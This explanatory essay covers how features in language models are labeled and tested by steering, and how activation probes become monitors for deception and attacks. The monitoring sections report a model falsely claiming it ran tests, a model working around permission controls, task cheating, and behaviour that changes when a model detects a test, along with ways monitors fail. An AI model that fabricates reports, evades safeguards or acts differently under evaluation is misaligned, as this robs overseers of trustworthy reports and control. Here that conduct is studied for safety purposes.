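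Templeton and colleagues treated a feature's influence on behavior as a separate claim, which they tested by steering. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. With the transit feature at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have. Raising the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model report an error in a correct program. When they gave the model a faulty program and set the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault.

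The researchers chose the names by looking at texts on which the features fired, then steered on prompts where the features were silent. Steering therefore tested new predictions based on the names, and these were right. But the activations were far above the normal range, so the results are weaker evidence of how much the model relies on these features. The evidence of normal use is better for the addition feature, which was among the ten features with the largest estimated effect on the output when the model computed the result of a program that adds. Amplifying it also made the model give 3 as the product of 1 and 2.

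Ronge and colleagues repeated the grading and the steering on a small scale with Llama 3.1. They got similar results for a feature about coffee, but found that steering often depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also found a feature in a later layer that was named "references to coffee" but fired on the word "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The effect of steering matched what activated the feature and showed that the name was wrong, but only because someone had thought to test a sentence about a funeral.

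### Cheap hypotheses

Reading max-activating examples is an unreliable way to settle what a feature represents. It works much better as weak reverse inference, which only has to suggest a hypothesis worth testing. The agent that Liu and colleagues built used about 758,000 tokens per feature to find and test its descriptions, so a dictionary of 34 million features would require about 26 trillion tokens at that rate. A researcher who can test only a few hundred features needs some way to choose them, and ranked lists of max-activating examples provide one for little more compute than running the text through the model once.

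Lists of the inputs that most excite a feature can also suggest features that nobody would have thought to look for. To train a probe, a researcher must first choose which property to read. *SAEExplainer* (2026) found a feature that responds specifically to the word "Hates" in film titles, a property few researchers would have chosen. An earlier description had called it a feature for third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it.

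A wrong name for a feature can misdirect research if others repeat it without checking, as Wager and colleagues feared would happen with the dACC. But checking is much easier in a network, where a dozen sentences about postponed matches would be enough to show that the name "train delays" is too narrow.

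## How are features labeled automatically, and do the labels predict what features do?

Researchers can't label millions of features by hand, so they use language models. Usually, one model, the explainer, reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, often with a few that activate it more weakly, and writes a short label such as "train delays". Another model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature will activate in new passages. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations.

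People use the labels for more than predicting activations. For example, a researcher who wants a model to stop discussing a topic may search the labels for that topic and suppress the features she finds. She assumes that a label which correctly describes a feature's inputs also describes its effect.

### How researchers score a label

For language models, the pipeline began with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. To test a label, they gave GPT-4 the label and a set of passages and had it predict the neuron's activation on every token. Given the label "train delays", for instance, it should predict high values on "the 8:15 is running late" and low values elsewhere. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations over all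 the passages. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly.

This method, called simulation, is expensive because the scorer makes a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compares it with two methods that cost at most a fifth as much. In detection, the scorer reads a passage and decides whether the feature activates anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. Fuzzing correlated most strongly with human scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

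Researchers now routinely use such scores to compare dictionaries. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders, samples 128 features from each dictionary. An explainer labels each feature from 15 samples, and GPT-5-mini predicts whether the feature will activate on 15 others. GPT-5-mini matched human judges 97.3 percent of the time. This agreement is good evidence that it applies labels as people do, but both could consistently apply a wrong label.

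Detection and fuzzing scores are usually given as balanced accuracy, the average of the scorer's accuracy on passages that activate the feature and on passages that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. Like Neurosynth's default prior, this measure ignores base rates. If a feature activates on 1 percent of ordinary passages, and a scorer correctly classifies 84 percent of each kind, only about 5 percent of the passages it picks out will activate the feature.

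### High scores without reading the label

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that a scorer can do well on some standard tests without using the label. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, stores fuzzing tests for many features of GPT-2 Small. Its passages are 17 tokens long and usually cut so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth token. The marks in activating passages therefore almost always include that token. For 500 random features, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

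The database does not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. When Chen instead placed the marks in the non-activating passages at random, the rule scored 0.880, which was not clearly better than the language models. But another rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, and it does not depend on where those marks are placed.

The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer. But a score of 0.838 alone doesn't show how much the label contributed to it. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the label, and repeating the test with labels shuffled between features. On passages cut at random places from ordinary text, a commercial model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with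 shuffled ones. Those labels did contain information about when the features activate, although 0.331 is a modest correlation.

Another check is to label features of an untrained network. Chen cites Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that features from a transformer with random weights also get good automated scores. The labels of these features can still be accurate, because even an untrained network starts with different numbers for "cat" and "tax", so a sparse autoencoder can find directions that respond to particular words. But the features cannot be part of a learned computation, because the network hasn't learned any. If features score about as well in a random network as in a trained one, a high score is not evidence that a feature has a function.

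Hoang and colleagues describe the converse check, in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but left either the encoders or the decoders of the autoencoders at their random starting values. These autoencoders worked about as well as fully trained ones for editing the model's behavior and for predicting properties from a few features with a probe. Intervention tests therefore also need such controls.

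Scores based on activations cannot measure a feature's effect, because every label would keep its score if a researcher scrambled all the later layers. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2023, using the example of a neuron that activates on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the label "periods" would score equally well in both cases.

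*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's neuron labels in two ways. The observational test checked whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit its label. The intervention test checked whether the neuron transmits the labeled concept to the output. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates on the observational test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the labeled concepts. Some of the causal failures may therefore be due to labels that were also wrong about the inputs.

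Better labels of the same kind would not necessarily be better at predicting what features do. Arad and colleagues cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* as finding a weak negative correlation, on average, between such labels' scores and the features' causal role. Picking features by how strongly their activity is associated with a model's answer has a similar problem, because a stronger association need not mean a larger effect when a researcher removes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a feature that ranked first of 39 on such a measure with one that ranked 23rd.

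### Labels written from a feature's effect

An explainer can also write labels from what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for a label:

- **Top inputs.** The explainer sees the five passages that most activate the feature, as in the usual pipeline.
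- **Vocabulary projection.** The explainer sees the tokens that the feature's direction d would promote or suppress if it went straight to the end of the network. One matrix multiplication gives a value for every token in the vocabulary: w = W × norm(d), where W is the matrix that turns the network's final activations into logits and norm is the rescaling that comes just before it.
- **Token change.** The researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. The explainer sees the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

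Unlike token change, vocabulary projection is not an intervention, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it correlative. It leaves out everything the later layers do to the direction, which may be why it worked worst for features in early layers.

They tested the labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label, and five unrelated ones. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first group. This standard is lenient because a label as broad as "sports" could pass even if the feature responds only to tennis.

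For the output test, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they amplified the feature in some runs and suppressed it in others, producing 12 texts. They did the same with two random features. A judge model read the label and the three sets of texts, and chose the set that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. To keep the texts comparable, the researchers set the strength of each intervention so that it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount.

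The study covered about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, labels from top inputs passed the output test 49.2 percent of the time, those from token change 54.9 percent and those from vocabulary projection 56.5 percent. Assuming the judge guessed whenever a label did not help, it recognized the effect of about 24 percent of features from top-input labels and about 35 percent from vocabulary-projection labels. By this estimate, most labels of either kind did not identify what the feature does to the text.

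Labels written from top inputs did better on the input test, and combining the sources improved results on both tests. Labels based on both top inputs and token changes passed the input test 67 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for top inputs alone. The best combined labels passed the output test for about 66 percent of residual-stream features, but only 45 to 50 percent of features in feed-forward layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that steering has less effect in a feed-forward layer because a single such layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

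A label that combines what activates a feature with how the feature affects the model's output can be better than a label based on either alone. For example, one feature activated mainly on sentences about business and competition, and amplifying it pushed the model's output toward war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

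Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 features whose labels had passed both tests and compared the label from top inputs with the label from vocabulary projection by hand. The two labels had similar meanings for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23 percent the projection gave a more general version of the same concept, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. Disagreement is probably more common in the dictionary as a whole, because this sample included only features that had passed both tests.

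Labels based on output can also lead researchers to inputs that a search had missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied features that had never activated in Neuronpedia's text collection, writing prompts from the words these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the residual stream and 9 percent of those in feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that opens every text, so trying many candidate tokens may have helped more than understanding the features.

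### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues used the same projection to sort features into those that mainly detect something in the text and those that mainly influence what comes next. For each feature they listed the 20 tokens that vocabulary projection ranks highest. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they ran the model on the phrase "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and took the listed token that then ranked highest in the model's prediction:

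P = (1 − rank of the token ÷ size of the vocabulary) × probability of the token

output score = P with the feature amplified − P without

If amplifying a feature makes a listed token the top prediction, with a probability of 0.8, the feature's output score is therefore nearly 0.8. The "primary" feature, which made the model repeat "school", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that produced a fluent sentence about messy hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

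In the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, features with high input scores were concentrated in the first half of the layers, and features with high output scores in the last third. Few features scored high on both. In the layers between, both scores were low, and Arad and colleagues think these features may have intermediate roles. The scores may also be a poor fit for these features, because both depend on a fixed list of 20 tokens. A feature that helps copy whichever name appears in the prompt, for example, would score low on both.

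Choosing features by output score improved steering. When features were amplified, the generated texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens each for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Part of this gain was to be expected, because the output score and the count of generated tokens use the same list.

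A benchmark called AxBench provides more independent evidence. It pairs features with concepts, and a language model judges whether the steered text expresses the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. In tests by Arad and colleagues, choosing features by output score raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, which is 1.9 and 1.2 times as high. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the scores AxBench had reported for sparse autoencoders, which were lower than their own scores without selection. Simply asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07 in AxBench's tests.

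### When the tennis feature produces soccer

Even a feature that has the intended effect may have it only at some strengths. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the words "My favorite sport is", which the model continued with "baseball". When they amplified a feature labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms" with a steering coefficient of 1, the favorite sport became soccer. At a coefficient of 2, it became tennis, and the model praised Serena Williams and Roger Federer. Amplifying a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and it stayed a robin at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.

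These cases are easy to overinterpret because each rests on one generated text per setting. Many disturbances could make a model switch from one popular sport to another, and amplifying random features would have shown how often this happens. The tennis feature might also slightly raise the probability of every sport, in which case "sports" would describe its effect at low strength better than "tennis". Measuring the probability of each sport at several strengths, with random features as a control, could distinguish these explanations.

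The example also shows a weakness in judging a steering effect by the label under test. Suppose the judge in Gur-Arieh's output test is given the label "tennis" and three sets of texts, one about soccer and two about unrelated topics. It would probably choose the soccer texts, and the label would pass. A researcher who amplifies the feature and searches the output for tennis may also count the matches and overlook everything else that changed.

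Circularity can enter earlier, when the explainer writes the label. A label based on token changes describes what amplifying the feature does, and the output test then amplifies the same feature. Because the prompts are new, the test shows whether the effect carries over to other text, but not whether the feature has this effect at the strengths that occur in ordinary use.

Researchers can reduce the problem by having someone describe the change before seeing any label, and by including close alternatives. If the judge has to choose between texts from a tennis feature, a soccer feature and a general sports feature, the label "tennis" succeeds only if it fits the tennis feature's text better than the others. This applies Machery's comparison of named rivals to effects instead of activations.

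### Agents that intervene before they write

Some recent systems make interventions part of the labeling process. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 represents its usual role as an assistant and the characters it plays. The researchers amplified or suppressed each feature while the model responded to 12 prompts, which produced 72 steered texts per feature, and generated 36 unsteered texts for comparison. A language model then described the most consistent change, and the researchers checked its descriptions by hand. The language model had no earlier label to confirm, but it also judged which texts showed the effect it had proposed.

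Some of the resulting labels would be hard to guess from inputs. Amplifying one feature made characters repeatedly ask whether they could help, as an assistant would, while keeping their own identities. Amplifying another made the model discuss how it would play a character instead of playing it. But Danilov and colleagues steered with twice each feature's peak activation, so their labels may not describe what the features normally do.

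An agent, meaning a language model that chooses its own next steps and uses tools, can also decide which intervention to try. Liu and colleagues built one that runs for up to ten rounds. It proposes a description of what activates a feature, another of what the feature promotes, and an account of how the two are connected. It then writes test prompts, intervenes on the feature in texts that activate it, and revises whichever description failed. The earlier agent by Han and colleagues also designs its own tests, but its tests measure only activations.

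Liu and colleagues score each description of a feature's effects by the share of the total increase in logits that falls on tokens fitting the description, minus a penalty if the description also covers tokens that the feature suppresses. The table compares their agent with Han's, the token-change method, and Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code. They tested Claude Code on only 25 features and the others on 100.

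| Method | Match with activating text | Match with promoted tokens | Language-model tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' agent | 78.3% | not tested | 796,000 |
| Token change | not tested | 27.8% | 4,840 |
| Claude Code, no budget limit | 94.0% | 54.8% | 13.3 million |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | 91.4% | 66.7% | 758,000 |

The gain from 27.8 to 66.7 percent is large, but the comparison favors the agent. The agent gets its score after each round and keeps its best attempt, whereas the token-change method produces one description without feedback. The agent can also change the prompts and the strength of the intervention between rounds. Measuring how much of the gain is better prediction would require new interventions in contexts the agent had not chosen. The score does not depend heavily on one judge, since a second language model agreed with 87 percent of the decisions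 about which descriptions of effects should pass.

The agent's descriptions also help explain why a feature's inputs and effects so often differ in meaning. Of the 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, 64 percent linked one concept to a related one. For example, a feature that responds to tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Only 7 percent had no apparent connection between inputs and effects, such as a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". An input label is therefore often a reasonable hint about a feature's effect, even when it doesn't describe that effect correctly.

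Liu and colleagues then used the descriptions to choose features for steering the smaller Gemma 2 on AxBench. Over all possible cutoffs, their choices scored 23 percent higher than no selection and 31 percent higher than choosing by Arad's output score, so the output score did about 6 percent worse than no selection. Arad and colleagues had tested a larger model, but the result suggests that their gain does not carry over to every setting.

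### Would testing every label cost too much?

Most labels still describe only inputs, perhaps because intervening takes more computation. Researchers can record every feature's activations at once when they run a model over a collection of text, but steering and ablation need separate runs for each feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues nevertheless estimate that, for Gemma 2, their output-based methods need two to three orders of magnitude less computation than searching for top inputs. This is right for vocabulary projection, which needs 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for all the feed-forward neurons in the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with 3.9 × 10¹⁶ for running the model over 25,000 passages of 128 tokens. But their figure for token change, 9.9 × 10¹³, seems to cover only one feature. At the same number of operations per token, that is enough to run the model on about 8,000 tokens, and each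 feature needs its own runs.

With 32 snippets of 32 tokens per feature, token change takes more compute than the paper's search for top inputs after about 3,100 features. Searching more text would raise that number. Still, of the two output-based methods, only the one that does not intervene is certain to take little compute for a whole dictionary.

Even so, intervening on every feature takes less compute than it sounds. The table gives the estimated compute for a dictionary of 34 million features, the size of the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text.

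| Test | For one feature | For 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify it on 32 snippets of 32 tokens | 32 forward passes | 1.1 billion forward passes, 35 billion tokens |
| Ablate it on 20 passages of 128 tokens | 20 forward passes | 680 million forward passes, 87 billion tokens |
| Generate 12 steered texts of 25 tokens, as in Gur-Arieh's output test | 300 generated tokens | 10 billion generated tokens |
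| Generate 72 steered texts, as Danilov and colleagues did | 72 texts | 2.4 billion texts |
| Let Liu and colleagues' agent investigate | 758,000 language-model tokens | 26 trillion language-model tokens |

Training a model on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass over it, so amplifying all 34 million features would take about as much computation as training the model on 12 billion tokens. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is around 0.1 percent of the computation used in the original training. A company that had trained a large model could afford this, though it would be difficult for a university group.

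Researchers can also estimate the effects of ablation with less compute. Ronge and colleagues point out that Templeton's team used gradients to do this instead of ablating every feature. The estimates correlated with the true effects of ablation much better than the features' activations did. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* warns that such an estimate can miss part of the effect, because the gradient may change as the researcher moves the activation. A researcher could use the estimates to find the features that seem to matter for some behavior, then ablate only those.

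Investigating every feature with an agent would take too much compute, mostly because a language model has to propose, test and revise descriptions, whatever kind of evidence it uses. Han's agent, which never intervenes on a feature, uses slightly more language-model tokens than Liu's, which does, so interventions are not the main reason. The compute required explains why nobody has tested a full dictionary thoroughly, but not why the quick label that every feature gets should be based on inputs alone. The idea of a causal score is not new, since the credits for the 2023 project by Bills and colleagues already list experiments in scoring labels by ablation.

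Many features have no single effect to label. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Removing a given feature rarely changed the logits in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with a simple structure, though these effects usually spanned several directions. The effects of features involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt were mostly scattered.

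A quick causal label would fail for a copying feature, one that helps the model repeat whatever followed an earlier phrase. Such a feature might raise the logit for "enlarged" in one prompt and for "Tuesday" in another. On random snippets with nothing to copy, it may raise neither. Averaging the changes over 32 snippets, as the token-change method does, would give the explainer a list of unrelated words, and the resulting label would either name a theme that isn't there or state that the feature does nothing. To label the feature correctly, a researcher has to intervene where it is normally active and describe the operation that connects each prompt to its effect.

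## When is reading activations the right method even though intervention is possible?

People who operate a model often need to know what it is doing in one particular run, whereas a label describes what a feature does in general. In one coding session, Claude Mythos 5.1 could write programs but not run them. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, then reported that the second version had won decisively in its test runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how researchers used a decoder to turn the model's activations into sentences. At the words about the test runs, the output included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

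Knowing what each component does in general would not have answered this question, because a component that contributes to fabrication might also be active when the model writes fiction or describes a hypothetical test. Ablating such a component during the session would not have answered it either. If the report changed, the component must have contributed to it, but ablation might also have changed an accurate report.

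The operators need only predictive reverse inference, so a reliable marker is enough. Reading the marker also takes very little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway.

### From probe to monitor

Turning a probe into a monitor takes five steps:

1. Collect transcripts that people have labeled as having some property, such as deception, and others that lack it.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations x at one layer for every token.
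3. Find a direction w and a constant b that separate the two groups.
4. Choose a threshold, using examples that played no part in the training.
5. While the model is in use, compute a score for each run and flag the run if the score is above the threshold.

In the simplest version, the probe averages over the n tokens of the run:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) ÷ n + b

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

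Training reduces a penalty, which is −ln p for an example with the property and −ln(1 − p) for one without it. For a deceptive transcript, the penalty is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 2.3 if p is 0.1. Because p depends on the mix of training examples, it can't be read directly as the probability that a run is deceptive. If half of the examples were deceptive, p has a prior of 0.5 built in, as Neurosynth's percentages do.

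None of these steps tests whether later layers use the direction w. If a researcher removed w from the activations after the probe had read them, and the model behaved as before, the monitor would be just as accurate. Weiskopf criticizes neuroscientists for neglecting explanation, but accepts that decoding success may be all that matters for some practical purposes, such as clinical diagnosis or a brain-controlled device. A monitor has a practical purpose of this kind.

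### Detection rates and false alarms

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments written by language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70 to 80 percent of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90 percent of the time on versions of those models trained to reason step by step. If the two kinds of argument were equally common and the errors evenly divided, 90 percent accuracy would mean a likelihood ratio of 9.

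Accuracy alone does not show how often a monitor would raise false alarms in real use. The most detailed figures on this come from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their work informed the monitors that Google now runs on Gemini. To choose thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless question about security.

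The table compares two of their probes. One averages over all tokens, as in the formula above. The other takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Both were trained on short inputs and on conversations with several turns, but not on very long inputs. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published error rates.

| Attacks and harmless inputs compared | Averaging probe: attacks caught, false alarms | Likelihood ratio | Window probe: attacks caught, false alarms | Likelihood ratio |
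|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks and ordinary coding requests | 86.3%, 1.05% | 82 | 91.4%, 0.7% | 131 |
| Short attacks and harmless security questions | 86.3%, 11.4% | 7.6 | 91.4%, 6.7% | 14 |
| Very long inputs with and without an attack | 0.9%, 0.5% | 1.7 | 97.0%, 1.2% | 79 |
| Conversations about security that turn into attacks and ones that stay harmless | 36.7%, 8.2% | 4.5 | 73.8%, 11.5% | 6.4 |

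The averaging probe monitors short requests well but is almost useless on long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A 50-token request makes up about one part in 18,000 of such an input, so it hardly moves the average even if its own score is high. Using the highest score instead solves this problem but gives a harmless input more chances to cross the threshold. One probe that used the maximum of a running average caught 98 percent of the long attacks but also flagged 14 percent of the harmless long inputs.

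The bottom row is less certain than the others. The published false-alarm rates for harmless conversations are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 of these conversations. The window probe flagged seven of them, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 22 percent.

Kramár and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash itself whether each input was an attack. It caught the same share of short attacks as the window probe, with fewer false alarms on ordinary requests but about twice as many on harmless security questions. Its weighted error over all the tests was 2.0 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the window probe. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

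### What a flag is worth

Suppose a probe for deception flags 95 percent of deceptive runs and 1 percent of honest ones. Its likelihood ratio is 95, which is strong evidence on the scale Poldrack used and about 40 times the ratio he found for Broca's area. The table shows what happens in a million runs.

| How common deception is | Deceptive runs | Deceptive runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Probability that a flagged run is deceptive |
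|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The top row may be the most realistic for serious misbehavior. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it caught the model working around permission controls and similar safeguards in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses. If 1 in 10,000 runs involved misbehavior, the probe could raise a false alarm on only about one honest run in 10,500 for half of its flags to be correct.

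On Machery's likelihoodist defense, a flag is equally strong evidence of deception in all four rows, because it is always 95 times as likely in a deceptive run as in an honest one. But an operator deciding whether to stop a run also needs the prior. In the top row, stopping every flagged run would mean stopping 105 honest runs for every deceptive one. That could still be sensible if stopping an honest run did little harm and letting a deceptive one continue could do a lot.

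Some responses to a flag do so little harm that they can be used even when nearly all flags are wrong. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards are triggered, a somewhat less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. If they flagged 4 percent of sessions and one session in 10,000 involved misuse, at most one flag in 400 would be correct. Users may tolerate this if a false flag gives them a slightly worse answer, but not if it closes their account.

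The calculation is more encouraging for runs that the probe does not flag, since only about one in 198,000 of them is deceptive with a prior of 1 in 10,000. A monitor can therefore reduce the number of runs that somebody needs to check, even if it is too unreliable to establish that any single run is deceptive.

### Conditioning on the task

Hutzler's advice to condition every probability on the task applies to a monitor because the prior probability of deception can differ greatly between tasks. A model that has just failed at something and must report on its work may be more likely to deceive than one translating a menu. If deception occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs overall but in 1 in 100 reports on failed work, a flag from the same monitor would imply a 0.9 percent chance of deception for runs in general and a 49 percent chance for such a report.

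The likelihood ratio changes with the task too, often in the opposite direction, because harmless users look most like attackers in the conversations where attacks are most common. Suppose that one in 20 long conversations about security turns into an attack. The window probe's ratio for such conversations is 6.4, so a flag means a 25 percent chance of an attack. Using the ratio of 131 from ordinary coding requests would give 87 percent instead.

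Conditioning on the task requires earlier data from the same task, which neuroscientists often lack. A model's operator may have millions of runs, nearly all of them honest, so she can estimate a deception probe's false-alarm rate in each kind of task from the share of runs it flags. To estimate the detection rate, she needs confirmed cases of deception in that kind of task, and there may be hardly any.

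A second test can make up for a low prior. If another monitor had the same ratio of 95 and made its mistakes independently, two flags together would raise the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 47 percent. Kramár and colleagues instead used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8 percent of inputs to Gemini gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped. The gain would be smaller where both methods mistake the same harmless inputs for attacks, and both had high false-alarm rates on the harmless security conversations.

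The decoder described in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 also served as a second stage, because researchers mostly applied it to transcripts that had already raised concern. Judging its output requires the same two rates as judging a probe. In one test, the model behaved well over many simulated months of conversation with a user who had come to depend on it. Nobody mentioned graders, but at several tokens the decoder described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring. The description was correct, but it is only weak evidence of what the model represented unless the decoder produces such descriptions less often for real conversations of the same kind. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, notes that a similar decoder might make things up, so researchers relied on descriptions that recurred at several tokens.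 Recurrence helps less than it seems if neighboring activations share most of their information.

### Replaying the same run

A monitor can identify a state without showing whether the state affected the model's behavior. To test whether it did, researchers can return to any point in the run and let the model continue with a direction suppressed or amplified, which no scanner allows. They can do this because a language model's run depends only on its weights, the text so far and the random numbers that select each token, all of which can be saved.

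Because the choice of tokens is partly random, one continuation is weak evidence. Suppose researchers generate 100 continuations from the same point in a transcript, and 40 contain a false claim. That number falls to 10 when they remove a particular direction, but only to 38 when they remove a random one. The first direction therefore contributed to false claims from this point on, though it may not do so in other runs.

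Anthropic has used suppression to study a model's awareness of being tested, meaning an internal representation that the situation is a test. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. For its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) inhibited these representations during automated audits, in which another model plays the user and tries to elicit misconduct. According to the result quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, certain kinds of misconduct increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, while the effects on other evaluations were limited.

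The card gives two interpretations. The model may cooperate with misuse more often in real conversations than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also check in real conversations. thezvi remarks that finding out which is right should not be hard. Researchers could remove the same direction while the model answers requests from real misuse attempts. If the model is usually careful only because it detects tests, the direction should be mostly inactive on these requests, and removing it should change little. If checking for tests helps the model recognize misuse, the direction should be active, and removing it should increase cooperation.

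The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports a similar experiment. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the representation again made the model cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception. But suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model.

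Suppression can also be incomplete. In the Opus 4.6 experiment, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them. Removing a single direction might not be enough if many directions encode the same concept. Boxo and colleagues repeatedly removed directions, as in amnesic probing, and found 20 that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. If test awareness is also spread across many directions, these experiments underestimate its effect.

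Amplification can correct a guess about which states are dangerous. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that in Mythos Preview, adding directions for positive emotions increased destructive actions, and adding directions for negative ones reduced them. A monitor built on the assumption that distress leads to destructive behavior would have tracked the wrong emotions.

Some recent conclusions about effects still rest on reading activations alone. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored what interpretability tools had found in each audit transcript. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 required readouts that connected the awareness to a concrete choice by the model, but reading activations cannot establish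 whether the awareness influenced that choice. cheema objects that the model's card gives almost no estimate of how test awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction. Replaying some of those transcripts with the awareness suppressed would provide such an estimate.

Researchers without access to activations can still change the input. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This result is preliminary and comes from a single environment. If it holds more widely, estimating the prior in the base-rate calculation from tests that the model recognizes would make it too low for real use.

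If researchers change the activations the probe reads, rerun the model, and get the same answer, the probe's flag may still have been correct. The probe may detect a signal that accompanies deception without causing it, in which case removing the signal wouldn't stop the deception. If the model does become honest after the change, researchers have learned what contributed to the original answer, but they still need other evidence that the original answer was deceptive.

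### Can a marker be trusted when conditions change?

A marker works only as long as something keeps it correlated with the state. Critics of probes with no known causal basis argue that this correlation can break without warning. Weiskopf calls classifiers "holistic and opportunistic". A probe trained on staged lies may have learned to detect role-play, and would then miss a lie told in earnest. The averaging probe's detection rate fell from 86 percent to less than 1 percent on longer inputs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which tries to make probes for malicious inputs work on new data, cites a 2025 paper on why such probes fail to generalize. If the model could not deceive without using some direction, a monitor on that direction would not depend on accidental cues such as role-play.

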